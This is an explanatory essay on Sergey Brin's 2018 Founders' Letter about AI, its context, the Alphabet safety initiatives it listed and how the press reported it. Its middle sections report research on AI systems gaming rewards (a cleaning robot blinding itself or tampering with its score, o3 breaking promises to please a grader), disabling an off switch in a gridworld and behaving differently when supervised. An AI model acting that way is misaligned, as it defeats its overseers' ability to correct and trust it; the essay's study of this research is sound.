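# Sergey Brin's April 2018 Founders' Letter on the promise and dangers of AI

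## What was the letter, and what did it say about AI?

Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter* is about 1,100 words long and addressed to the company's shareholders. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and was then Alphabet's president, wrote it and published it on 27 April 2018. Alphabet is the holding company that has owned Google since 2015. Brin called the "new spring" of artificial intelligence the "most significant development in computing in my lifetime", and then asked, in five short questions, how the technology would affect jobs, fairness and safety, whether it would manipulate people, and whether anyone could understand how it works. The title says 2017 because each letter looks back on the year before. Alphabet's "2018 Founders' Letter" is a different document, which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote a year later.

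The founders' letters began in 2004, when Google first sold shares to the public. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the prospectus, Brin's co-founder, Larry Page, told investors that the two would take turns writing to them every year. CNN Money (2004) pointed to a footnote in which the pair credited Warren Buffett's essays to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders as a model. The 2004 letter also included "Don't be evil" as a promise to investors. Page said openly that new investors would have little say over strategy, since the founders and other early holders kept shares with ten votes each, while the new shares carried one. A Founders' Letter is therefore a personal essay from the people who control the company to part-owners who mostly can't overrule them.

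Page added Pichai to the rotation of letter writers in 2015, according to a note at the end of Alphabet's *2018 Founders' Letter*. Brin's April 2018 letter was his first since Google's *2014 Founders' Letter* and the last by either founder. Pichai wrote the next one, which is the last listed in the company's index, Alphabet's *Founders' Letters*.

Brin wrote the letter at a difficult time for the technology industry. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had helped elect Donald Trump, had obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users, according to *Facebook Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Davies, 2018). On 18 March, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2019).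 Worldcrunch's *Error 2018* (2018) discussed both events alongside a European plan to tax digital companies and used the term "techlash". Google was also under pressure from officials. A Senate committee had invited Pichai to a hearing on 10 April with the heads of Facebook and Twitter, SecurityWeek reported. The European Union's data-protection supervisor was warning of "attempts to game the system" as new privacy rules approached, according to the Benton Institute's *Are Google and Facebook Undermining Europe's Privacy Rules?* Pulse's *Silicon Valley has outgrown the time of being 'wide-eyed and idealistic'* reprinted the letter and set it against the Facebook scandal and the Uber death, though Brin named neither.

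### What Brin had thought of AI before

Fifteen months earlier, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Brin had admitted that he "didn't pay attention to [AI] at all, to be perfectly honest", according to the Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin* (2017). He had trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, when "everybody knew that AI didn't work".

This was more than ordinary modesty, because Brin ran the division where the work began. Google Brain, the company's AI research group, started inside Google X, the division for long-shot projects. In *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (World Economic Forum, 2017), Brin recalled that Jeff Dean, one of the group's lead researchers, came to tell him in 2011 that the computer had made a picture of a cat, and that he brushed Dean off. Pichai, by contrast, wrote in Alphabet's 2018 letter that he had an "a-ha moment" in a meeting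 where the team explained the result, which he dated to 2012. He realized then that machine learning was going to work.

Google's cat result came from a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, or nodes. In *They used physics to find patterns in information*, Davour (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe that a computer follows step by step. A neural network has no such recipe for recognising a cat, but learns from examples. Its nodes hold values, and training strengthens or weakens the connections between them until the network responds to patterns in the data. Google's network learned the visual concept of a cat without anyone teaching it that concept, and Pichai took this as a sign that very large networks might be practical.

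Researchers began working on the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s. Discouraging theoretical results at the end of the 1960s put many of them off. New ideas revived the field in the 1980s, but according to Davour, many lost interest again in the 1990s. People in the field call such slumps, when both funding and confidence fall, "AI winters". This history is the background to Brin's remark in the letter that when he and Page started Google in 1998, neural networks were "a forgotten footnote in computer science", left over from the AI winter of the 1980s.

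His dating of the AI winter is a little loose. A commercial slump did begin in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, but neural networks were reviving for much of the 1980s. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) gives the 1990s as its example of a winter, so the method fell out of favour while Brin was a student. "Forgotten" is also too strong, since Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for this work, kept working on neural networks throughout.

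In 2008 Brin was already optimistic about some of what people now call AI. He wrote Google's *2008 Founders' Letter*, which both founders signed, and its section headed "AI" covers machine translation, speech recognition, face recognition and the prediction of flu outbreaks from search records. He wrote that many at Google thought human-level AI "still quite distant", but he expected image processing, speech recognition and language processing to become standard within ten years. All three appear among the everyday products he listed in 2018. His forecast was about right, but he did not foresee the role of neural networks. He credited faster computers and larger stores of data, and did not mention neural networks in the 2008 letter.

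At Davos, Brin drew a lesson from this about predicting what AI might do next: "I think it's impossible to forecast accurately." He joked that he felt like "the Luddite in the room" among so many enthusiasts, referring to the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Since he had once dismissed the cat, he seems to have had some reason to put his thoughts about AI's effects as questions in the letter.

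### The text, from beginning to end

Brin opens by quoting the first lines of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, from the best of times and the worst of times to "the spring of hope" and "the winter of despair". He takes two of his section headings from the quotation, which suits AI because people in the field already call its slumps "winters". He then states his theme, that an era of great possibility calls for "tremendous thoughtfulness and responsibility".

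The first section is about computing power, which engineers measure in floating point operations per second, roughly the number of sums a machine can do each second with decimal numbers. Brin writes that the Pentium II processors Google used in its first year managed about 100 million. The graphics chips, or GPUs, it used in 2018 managed about 20 trillion, which he says is 200,000 times as many. Google's own TPUs, which it designs for machine learning, reached 180 trillion. That is 1.8 million times the Pentium II figure, though Brin doesn't state this ratio.

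He then jokes about quantum computers, which could solve certain problems exponentially faster than ordinary machines. He writes that one with 333 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and error correction would "live up to our name", and he prints the speedup in full as a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, which is a googol, the source of Google's name. The arithmetic is right, since each qubit doubles the number of possible states and 2 to the power of 333 is about 1.75 × 10^100. Google had only a 72-qubit prototype, and Brin wrote "if we are successful" even about that.

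Brin attributes the boom to three causes. Chips have kept improving, though more slowly by some measures, and video games and cryptocurrencies have raised demand for GPUs. The third cause, which he considers the most important, is machine learning itself. Powerful processors make it possible, and it gives companies a reason to build more powerful ones. Later in the letter, Brin expects the technology to keep evolving "rapidly", but he doesn't discuss what that speed means for the people who have to answer his questions.

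Then comes "The Spring of Hope", the section on AI. After the lines about the new spring and the forgotten footnote, Brin lists eleven uses that Alphabet makes of neural networks. Most are in consumer products:

- understanding images in Google Photos
- better sound and camera quality in Google's devices
- speech for the Google Home speaker
- translation of over 100 languages
- captions in 10 languages for more than a billion YouTube videos
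- short suggested replies to emails

The other uses are more varied. Neural networks help cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, tell objects apart "safely". They save energy in data centres, help doctors diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes, and have found new planetary systems. The eleventh use is AutoML, in which neural networks help create better neural networks. People who fear losing control of AI often point to AI that improves AI, because it could make progress much faster than anyone can check, but Brin lists AutoML without further comment.

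Brin then cautions that such powerful tools also bring "new questions and responsibilities", and he asks five questions in a row.

In the letter, Brin asks how AI will affect employment "across different sectors" but gives no answer. At Davos he had been hopeful, saying that machines would take over mundane tasks and people would find more creative things to do. He had also said that many people find deep meaning in the jobs they have.

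His second question is how people can understand what these systems are doing "under the hood". This is difficult because a neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, rather than in rules that a programmer wrote and a colleague could read. Larger networks are even harder to understand. Davour compares a 1982 network with 30 nodes and 435 connections to today's language models, which can have more than a trillion adjustable values.

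The third question, "What about measures of fairness?", is the vaguest. Brin may have meant statistical tests of whether a system treats different groups of people alike, or steps to make it do so. Both concern a real problem, because a system that learns from examples can also learn any prejudice they contain.

Of Brin's questions, "How might they manipulate people?" has the most obvious link to that spring's news. SecurityWeek had described Cambridge Analytica as using Facebook data to try to manipulate American voters. But "they" refers to AI tools, and Brin doesn't say whether he means people using AI to manipulate others or systems that steer their own users. The second reading could also apply to his own company, which depended on advertising.

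The last of the five questions is "Are they safe?" Brin says serious thought and research is going into all five, but he elaborates only on safety. Safety concerns, he writes, range from "the fears of sci-fi style sentience" to "more near-term questions" such as checking how well self-driving cars perform. His wording separates the two, since he calls the distant concerns science-fiction "fears" and the near-term ones "questions". "Sentience" is also an awkward label for the distant concerns. It means the capacity to feel, while the usual worry about advanced AI is that a very capable system will pursue the wrong goal, which it could do without feeling anything.

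Brin's near-term concern, "validating the performance of self-driving cars", is a fair description of what had gone wrong at Uber before the Tempe crash. Uber was testing a car on a public road with a perception system that could not handle someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, published after Brin's letter, found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The board did not blame the software alone. It gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and found that Uber's weak safety culture contributed.

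Brin lists four safety initiatives, then closes the AI section by saying he expects Alphabet to "continue to be a leader" in both the technology and the ethics of machine learning. The word "continue" assumes that Alphabet already led in ethics, and he offers only the four initiatives as evidence. He later changed his mind somewhat about its lead in the technology. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports him saying that Google "messed up" by investing too little in AI. Asked on the same occasion where AI was going, he gave much the same answer as at Davos: "we just don't know".

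The rest of the letter is mostly company news, with a few remarks on responsibility. Brin reports that Waymo had passed 5 million miles of testing and that seven Google products each had more than a billion monthly users. He concludes that Google must develop these products with "ever more care and thoughtfulness", because expectations of technology differ by nationality, culture and politics. In the final section he writes that technology companies have historically been "wide-eyed and idealistic". He thinks their inventions have overwhelmingly made life better for billions of people, but he accepts that critics around the world are raising "very legitimate and pertinent issues". He describes the path ahead as one "we must tread with deep responsibility, care, and humility", and says that doing so is Alphabet's goal. In these closing lines he discusses technology in general, including the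 internet and mobile phones, and does not mention AI.

### How much of it is about risk, and what is missing

About 115 of the letter's roughly 1,080 words concern the risks of AI. The five questions account for 32 of these, and the four initiatives and the sentence introducing them account for about 30 more. A single 29-word sentence describes what the safety problems might be. More than twice as many words concern computing power as all the risks together. Word count is a crude measure, and the passages about responsibility at the start and end affect the tone of the whole letter, but those passages would fit almost any technology.

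Even 115 words was a change from earlier letters. A year before, in Alphabet's *2016 Founders' Letter*, Page praised the "significant dividends" machine learning was already producing and mentioned no risks. Brin's 2008 section on AI contains an assurance about privacy and otherwise only good news. In his letter for 2014, he weighed one danger, that of self-driving cars, against over a million road deaths a year worldwide and called the cars "a risk worth taking". He did not weigh AI's dangers against its benefits in this way in 2018.

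Brin does not say when the problems might become serious or how likely they are. He singles out safety among the five questions with the words "most notably", but he does not rank the dangers or mention human extinction. He announces no new rule and no budget for safety research, and he does not promise to delay or withhold anything. Some of these omissions are excusable, since a short letter to shareholders is hardly the place for a research programme, and leaving out dates and odds is consistent with thinking AI impossible to forecast. But this does not excuse the lack of rules, money or promises, which a company can commit to without knowing the future. Brin also does not mention military uses of AI, at a time when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret drone video.

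## What safety work did the letter point to?

Brin listed four "noteworthy initiatives on AI safety": Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion, a blog post announcing a research paper; DeepMind Ethics & Society, an ethics unit; PAIR, a programme on how people use AI; and the Partnership on AI, an industry association. The oldest dated from June 2016 and the newest from October 2017. In the letter as Pulse reprinted it, Brin gave only their names and did not tell shareholders what any of them had done. Only the first is mainly about safety as researchers use the word, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend without causing harm. BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash* (2018) more accurately described the four as efforts on "the safety and ethics of AI".

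### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Chris Olah, a researcher at Google Brain, wrote the blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and announced a paper by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley that tried to do better. That paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), described the dangers as problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on straight away.

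"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, in which a designer has a goal in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. This definition excludes deliberate misuse. The paper also supports work on fairness, privacy, security and economics but does not cover those topics. The most substantial item on Brin's list therefore deliberately leaves out two of his five questions, the ones about jobs and fairness.

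The authors saw no need to invoke superintelligent machines either, because they thought such scenarios led to imprecise speculation. Olah called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Brin divided safety into science-fiction fears and near-term checks, and problems like these, which are small now and grow as systems become more capable, don't clearly fit either category.

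Most of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. The running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

The first problem is side effects. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers could deduct points for broken vases, but they can't list everything in an office that a robot could damage. A more general approach is to penalise any change to the surroundings. The simplest penalty measures how much the room differs from its starting state, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries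 a heavy box could cause harm.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it might make more messes. If the designers notice that a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and they reward it for using bleach, it could pour the bleach down the drain. In each case the robot is maximising the score its designers wrote down, so it has not malfunctioned. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

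Amodei and colleagues cite a similar case from a real experiment, in which an evolutionary program meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They argue that such cases have common causes. A robot's sensors show it only part of the office, so its reward can only be a rough measure of cleanliness. Complicated systems have more bugs to exploit. Some physical device has to compute the score, so a sufficiently capable system could tamper with that device. If a person provides the reward, the system could gain by coercing that person.

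"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes ten possible defences. Capping the reward would discourage extreme strategies for getting huge scores, but it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers could plant "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when a system exploits them, though a capable enough system might recognise the trap. The paper concludes that "fully solving this problem seems very difficult".

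The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because good supervision takes too long to provide for every training example. Ideally, someone would spend hours inspecting the office before scoring the robot, but designers have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can't learn from these checks to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask the owners every time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests showing a program its true reward only occasionally and having it learn which quick checks predict that reward. The paper proposes Atari games as a first test.

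The last two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means that the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained in, such as when a robot uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor. Uber's failure in Tempe, where the software could not cope with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, seems related to this problem. If so, the paper also had some bearing on self-driving cars, Brin's near-term example.

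*Concrete Problems* is a research agenda that reviews earlier work and proposes experiments but reports no results of its own. It gave the field a shared vocabulary. More than seven years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treated it as a "commonly cited taxonomy" and tested three of its problems against real cases to find what such frameworks miss.

Reward hacking has since gone from a thought experiment to a practical concern for AI companies. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related and broader tendency in OpenAI's o3 model. They found that during training without safety measures, the model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers. In one test in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*,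 a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Dario Amodei, one of the paper's two lead authors, had already left Google for OpenAI when Brin cited the work. He and Olah, the other lead author, later helped to found Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors in AI. Their co-author John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also worked at Anthropic for a time. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

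Christiano's tone has changed a good deal since 2016. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that an AI "accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He and his co-authors had used the same word for their subject. According to Patel, Christiano expects fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

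### DeepMind's ethics unit and its safety team

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had one group working on ethics and another on technical safety. Brin named only the ethics group. In a post four months before the letter, DeepMind (2017) mentioned an "established technical safety team" separately from the recent launch of its ethics group, Ethics & Society.

Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, ran the ethics unit. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that it aimed to turn ethical principles into something engineers could use and to prepare the public to foresee and steer AI's effects. Their premise was that AI should remain under "meaningful human control". They also promised to fund outside research and take advice from a group of independent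 fellows.

SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight people, a number DeepMind hoped to triple within a year, and linked the launch to criticism of the company for improper use of health data. The unit planned to begin publishing research in 2018, according to IBTimes UK, so it can have published little by April. The unit was separate from the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. That board first met in early 2016, and its members and discussions remained secret, as Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) noted, citing The Guardian.

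The technical team, by contrast, had already published experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017) turned eight safety problems into simple games. In each, a program moves one square at a time on a board of at most ten squares by ten. The program sees its reward but not a second score, which the researchers use to measure what they really want.

One of these games tests whether a program will let people switch it off. The program has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point with every step. The short route crosses a square that stops the program half the time, and a stopped program keeps losing points until the game ends, after up to 100 steps. A detour crosses a button that disables the off switch. The short route scores below zero on average, because the program gets a little under 50 points half the time and loses about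 100 the other half. On the detour, the program loses a few more points but always reaches the goal. A program trained only to maximize its reward will therefore learn to press the button, although the researchers want it to leave the switch alone.

In another game, a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. In a game that draws on *Concrete Problems*, the program can push a box into a corner but can't get it out again.

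Two standard learning programs collected the visible rewards fairly well but did badly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither program could pursue a goal it had no access to. The result demonstrates the problem clearly, but it can't show how often it would arise in a real product. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong had found some partial solutions in 2016, showing that certain learning methods are indifferent to interruption and that a simple change can sometimes make others indifferent too.

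Leike and colleagues wrote that they chose these problems with very powerful systems in mind, including artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers inside Alphabet were therefore doing technical work on the distant end of Brin's range, which he had summed up as "sci-fi style sentience". That work would have been a better answer to "Are they safe?" than the ethics unit was. It is unclear why he left it out, though perhaps a unit with a name and a public launch was easier to list.

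Ethics & Society lasted for some years after the letter. DeepMind's undated page *Safety and Ethics* says the unit supported public discussions and citizens' juries with the Royal Society and the RSA, and gave unrestricted grants to universities. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and the combined laboratory's current page, *Responsibility & Safety*, does not name the unit. The page lists teams for ethics and technical safety and two councils. One council reviews projects against the company's AI Principles, and the other, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from AGI. Both councils are internal, whereas the 2017 unit had outside fellows and an explicit aim of helping society direct the technology.

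### PAIR and the Partnership on AI

PAIR, short for People + AI Research, began at Google Brain in July 2017 under Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. It had 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) divided the group's work into research for engineers, for professionals such as doctors and farmers, and for everyday users. They wrote about good design and making AI "broadly inclusive", but hardly mentioned danger.

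By April 2018 PAIR had released two free tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, which let engineers inspect the data they use to train a system. It had also held a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in September 2017, attended by about 100 people, perhaps half of them from Google, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference* (2017). The tools can help with fairness, since an engineer who sees that some group is missing from the data can try to correct the gap. They help less with Brin's question about what happens "under the hood", because they show what goes into a neural network and not what the network does with it. Viégas and Wattenberg later said that PAIR also worked on that second problem, on tools for medical staff and on guidelines for designers. Google Brain, where PAIR began, ceased to exist in the 2023 merger, when Google left its work on responsible AI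 with a separate division, Google Research.

The Partnership on AI is the only one of the four that Alphabet did not control. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit on 28 September 2016. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) described it as a forum that would improve public understanding of AI and develop best practices. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were its first co-chairs, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016). eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported that the founders said it would not lobby governments, at least for the moment.

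Apple joined the Partnership on AI in January 2017, and by 2019 the group had more than 100 member organisations, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. Google DeepMind still lists it as a partner, on a page that also mentions the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up in 2023 for the most advanced models. A forum can spread good practice, but membership in one is weak evidence of safety research at Alphabet.

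### How well the list answered the questions

Brin wrote that "serious thought and research" was going into all five issues. This was true of safety, though he could have made a better case for it, and largely true of the question about understanding. DeepMind was working on ways to explain how its systems reach their results, and PAIR was building tools for engineers. Nobody has fully answered that question since. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term aim of explaining neural networks completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months, partly because more of the models' thinking now happens without appearing in their written reasoning.

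The list includes less work on fairness, though PAIR's tools were a start. Legassick and Harding mentioned research on racism in criminal justice algorithms, but as an example of what others had achieved.

The work the letter pointed to covered jobs less well. When Legassick and Harding announced the ethics unit, they promised to study AI's real-world effects in general but did not mention employment. PAIR asked how AI could "aid and augment professionals", which assumes they remain employed.

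Manipulation is the concern this work covers least. None of the four initiatives' founding announcements mentions it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" touches on it in passing, when it says that a system should pursue its reward without trying to manipulate people. The paper also describes an advertising program that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them even more popular. The example is relevant to Google's own advertising business, but the paper treats it as an engineering fault that costs some revenue and does not consider how it affects the people who see the ads.

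Google has since started to test for manipulation. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. The threshold covers models that could systematically manipulate users in direct interaction, causing severe harm on a large scale. According to the report, Google evaluated Gemini 3 against the framework's thresholds before release.

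## Was it a warning, as the press reported?

In his letter, Brin acknowledges that AI raises problems, but he hardly warns anyone about them. Reporters disagreed about what kind of document it was, so people who followed the news between 27 and 30 April 2018 could easily have thought it was a warning.

Mark Bergen of Bloomberg wrote one of the most restrained accounts, which BloombergQuint carried. He noted that Google's leaders usually send shareholders something "quirky", but that this letter "struck a decidedly somber note". He accurately described the letter as starting optimistically and then turning to the consequences of progress, and he never called it a warning.

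Business Insider's story, which Pulse republished, emphasized the change more, calling it a "striking shift in tone" for a Silicon Valley leader. It noted that Brin had at times dismissed public worries about technology as "hypothetical situations". The story did use the verb "warned", but for Brin's view that companies had a responsibility to consider their effect on society. Reuters also reported a change of tone and added that Brin named no actions.

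Other outlets treated the letter mainly as news about Google's progress. CNBC led with the company's uses of AI, and 9to5Google covered the "technology renaissance" before the questions about jobs, fairness and safety. The Register, a British technology site, mocked the letter under the headline *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI*, though Brin had made no such promise. Its reporter observed that Brin had not asked of AI, "Will they serve ads really well?" The joke had a serious point about a company that earns its money from advertising and personal data.

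### Alarming headlines, calmer articles

The Verge's headline had Brin warning of "the threat from AI". Wired's was *Google Cofounder Sergey Brin Warns of AI's Dark Side* (2018), but the article hardly supports it. In the first paragraph, the reporter wrote that Brin "finds time to namecheck possible downsides", which suggests he mentioned them only briefly. Most of the next few paragraphs are about neural networks, faster chips and the googol joke. The reporter then noted that Brin ended his discussion of the downsides "on a soothing note", with Alphabet's research and its membership of the Partnership on AI. Readers needed the whole article, not just the headline, to get a fair idea of the letter.

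Other sites repeated the headline, so many people probably saw little more than that. Slashdot's *Google Cofounder Sergey Brin Warns of AI's Dark Side* put Wired's headline above The Verge's opening, which referred to "many potential threats", then added Wired's paragraphs on chips and neural networks but left out the "soothing note". TechNadu used a similar headline, *Sergey Brin Talks About The Threats From AI*, but Spasojevic's article referred more mildly to Brin's "worries" about jobs and society. PYMNTS's *Google's Brin Touts AI Possibilities But Warns Of Its Danger* gave more space to photos, translation and email replies than to any danger.

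Brin never uses the words "threat", "danger", "risk" or "warning" in the letter. He writes of "questions", "concerns", "issues" and, once, "fears". The only dark passage is in the quotation from Dickens.

### The "sci-fi style sentience" sentence

The most dramatic coverage came from that single use of "fears". Brin put "the fears of sci-fi style sentience" at the far end of his range of safety concerns. He doesn't say whose fears they are, that he shares them, or that they are silly, although "sci-fi style" hardly suggests he thought them pressing.

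The Independent's *Google founder warns of AI's 'sci-fi style sentience' potential* reported this as a prediction. Its first sentence attributed to Brin the view that AI's evolution "could lead to doomsday scenarios seen in science fiction". Brin's actual sentence, quoted further down, made no such claim. The article then cited two people who really had raised alarms: Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and co-founded OpenAI. This made Brin sound like Musk's ally, even though the article described Musk's concerns as being about DeepMind, a company Brin's own firm owned.

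Teslarati, a site that follows Musk's companies, said Brin had taken "a rather similar stance" to Musk's and had joined a line of people warning about AI that included Stephen Hawking. Its article was headlined *Google's Sergey Brin talks AI safety efforts to prevent 'sci-fi style sentience'*, but Brin had not said this was the purpose of Alphabet's safety work, and none of the four initiatives he listed was an attempt to stop machines from becoming sentient.

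Smaller changes also made the letter sound more like a warning. City AM's *Google exec Sergey Brin urges caution over future of AI* quoted the five questions and the "sci-fi" sentence but left out the sentence between them, in which Brin says that serious thought and research are going into all of these issues. Without it, the fears of sentience look like his answer to "Are they safe?" The article also mentioned a forecast, unrelated to Brin, that AI could cause a nuclear war by 2040. GearBrain's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin flags concerns over safety of AI* overstated his doubt by reporting that he had "questioned the safety" of the technology, when he had asked whether it was safe.

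Some reporters also credited Brin with things he hadn't written. PhoneArena's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin is cautious about the future of AI* quoted him as writing "With great power comes great responsibility", a line that isn't in the letter. Brackett, in *Google co-founder's letter focuses on the dangers and promises of A.I*, said Brin had cautioned readers about privacy, which the letter doesn't mention. Brackett also wrote that the letter "focused heavily" on Alphabet's efforts to make AI safe and ethical, though Brin covered those efforts only with a list of names.

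That last mistake makes the company look better, and research on British news from the same year suggests that mistakes of this kind were more typical. For Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, researchers analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets and found that journalists often amplified the industry's self-interested claims. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, and 12% mentioned Musk. The study was not about Brin's letter, but coverage of the letter fits the pattern quite well. Reporters started from an executive's announcement, several compared Brin with Musk, and few asked whether Alphabet really led in the ethics of AI.

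### The comparison with Musk

People expect a warning to assert a danger, indicate how likely or serious it is, and call for action. It needn't do all three (a "wet floor" sign doesn't indicate how likely a fall is), but a text that does none of them is hard to call a warning.

Brin's letter only partly passes the first test. He never says outright that AI could cause a particular harm, but his question "How might they manipulate people?" presupposes that AI tools might do so. He also asks "How will they affect employment", which assumes an effect but not necessarily a bad one, and "Are they safe?", which assumes nothing. In his closing section, he calls the issues people are raising about technology "very legitimate and pertinent", which concedes that the critics have a case.

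The letter fails the second test, since Brin doesn't say how likely or how serious any of the dangers are. On the third, he writes that "we" must proceed with responsibility, care and humility, which asks for a certain attitude, mostly from Alphabet. He asks nothing of governments or competitors, and he reassures shareholders without asking them to do anything.

Musk's statements that spring were quite different. On 11 March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, he said that AI "scares the hell out of me" (Preliasco, 2018, *Our Last Innovation?*). He told the audience that AI was more dangerous than nuclear warheads "by a lot", according to IBTimes India, and that a public body should have the power to oversee its development. He also called the lack of oversight "insane", as Global News reported in *Elon Musk calls lack of A.I. oversight 'insane'* (2018).

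Musk repeated the message in a documentary, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which he promoted three weeks before Brin's letter. He said in the film that it was "pretty obvious" that the world was heading rapidly toward digital superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds any human. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, he said that a company or small group that built such a system could take over the world and, separately, that an AI that became a dictator would never die. Ducharme (2018) merged these points in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, making the developer the immortal dictator. Musk was therefore also misreported, but his original claims were alarming. Although he gave no probability, he asserted a danger, ranked it and demanded government action.

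The two men were also mostly talking about different dangers. Syrmopoulos reported in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* that Musk told the Austin audience narrow AI, which does one sort of task, would lead to lost jobs and better weapons but was "not a species-level risk". Musk said superintelligence was such a risk. Brin began his questions with jobs, which Musk had put among the lesser problems, and touched on Musk's main worry only in the phrase about science fiction.

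Brin's phrase was not unusual for the time. Metz (2018) wrote that June, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, that machines able to outthink people still felt like science fiction, even though the argument about them had spread across the technology industry. Brin acknowledged that such fears were part of the subject by listing them, but he did not take Musk's side, or any other, in the argument.

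### Was the tone new?

Bloomberg and Business Insider had a better case when they reported a change of tone. The earlier Founders' Letters show that they were largely right about the change in tone on AI.

The closest precedent is Brin's 2014 letter, in which he called self-driving cars "a risk worth taking". He could have been admitting that the cars might hurt people, or saying only that the project might fail. The letter's next paragraph supports the second reading, where he calls such projects "very challenging" and their outcomes "far from certain". Either way, he uses the word "risk" to argue for going ahead.

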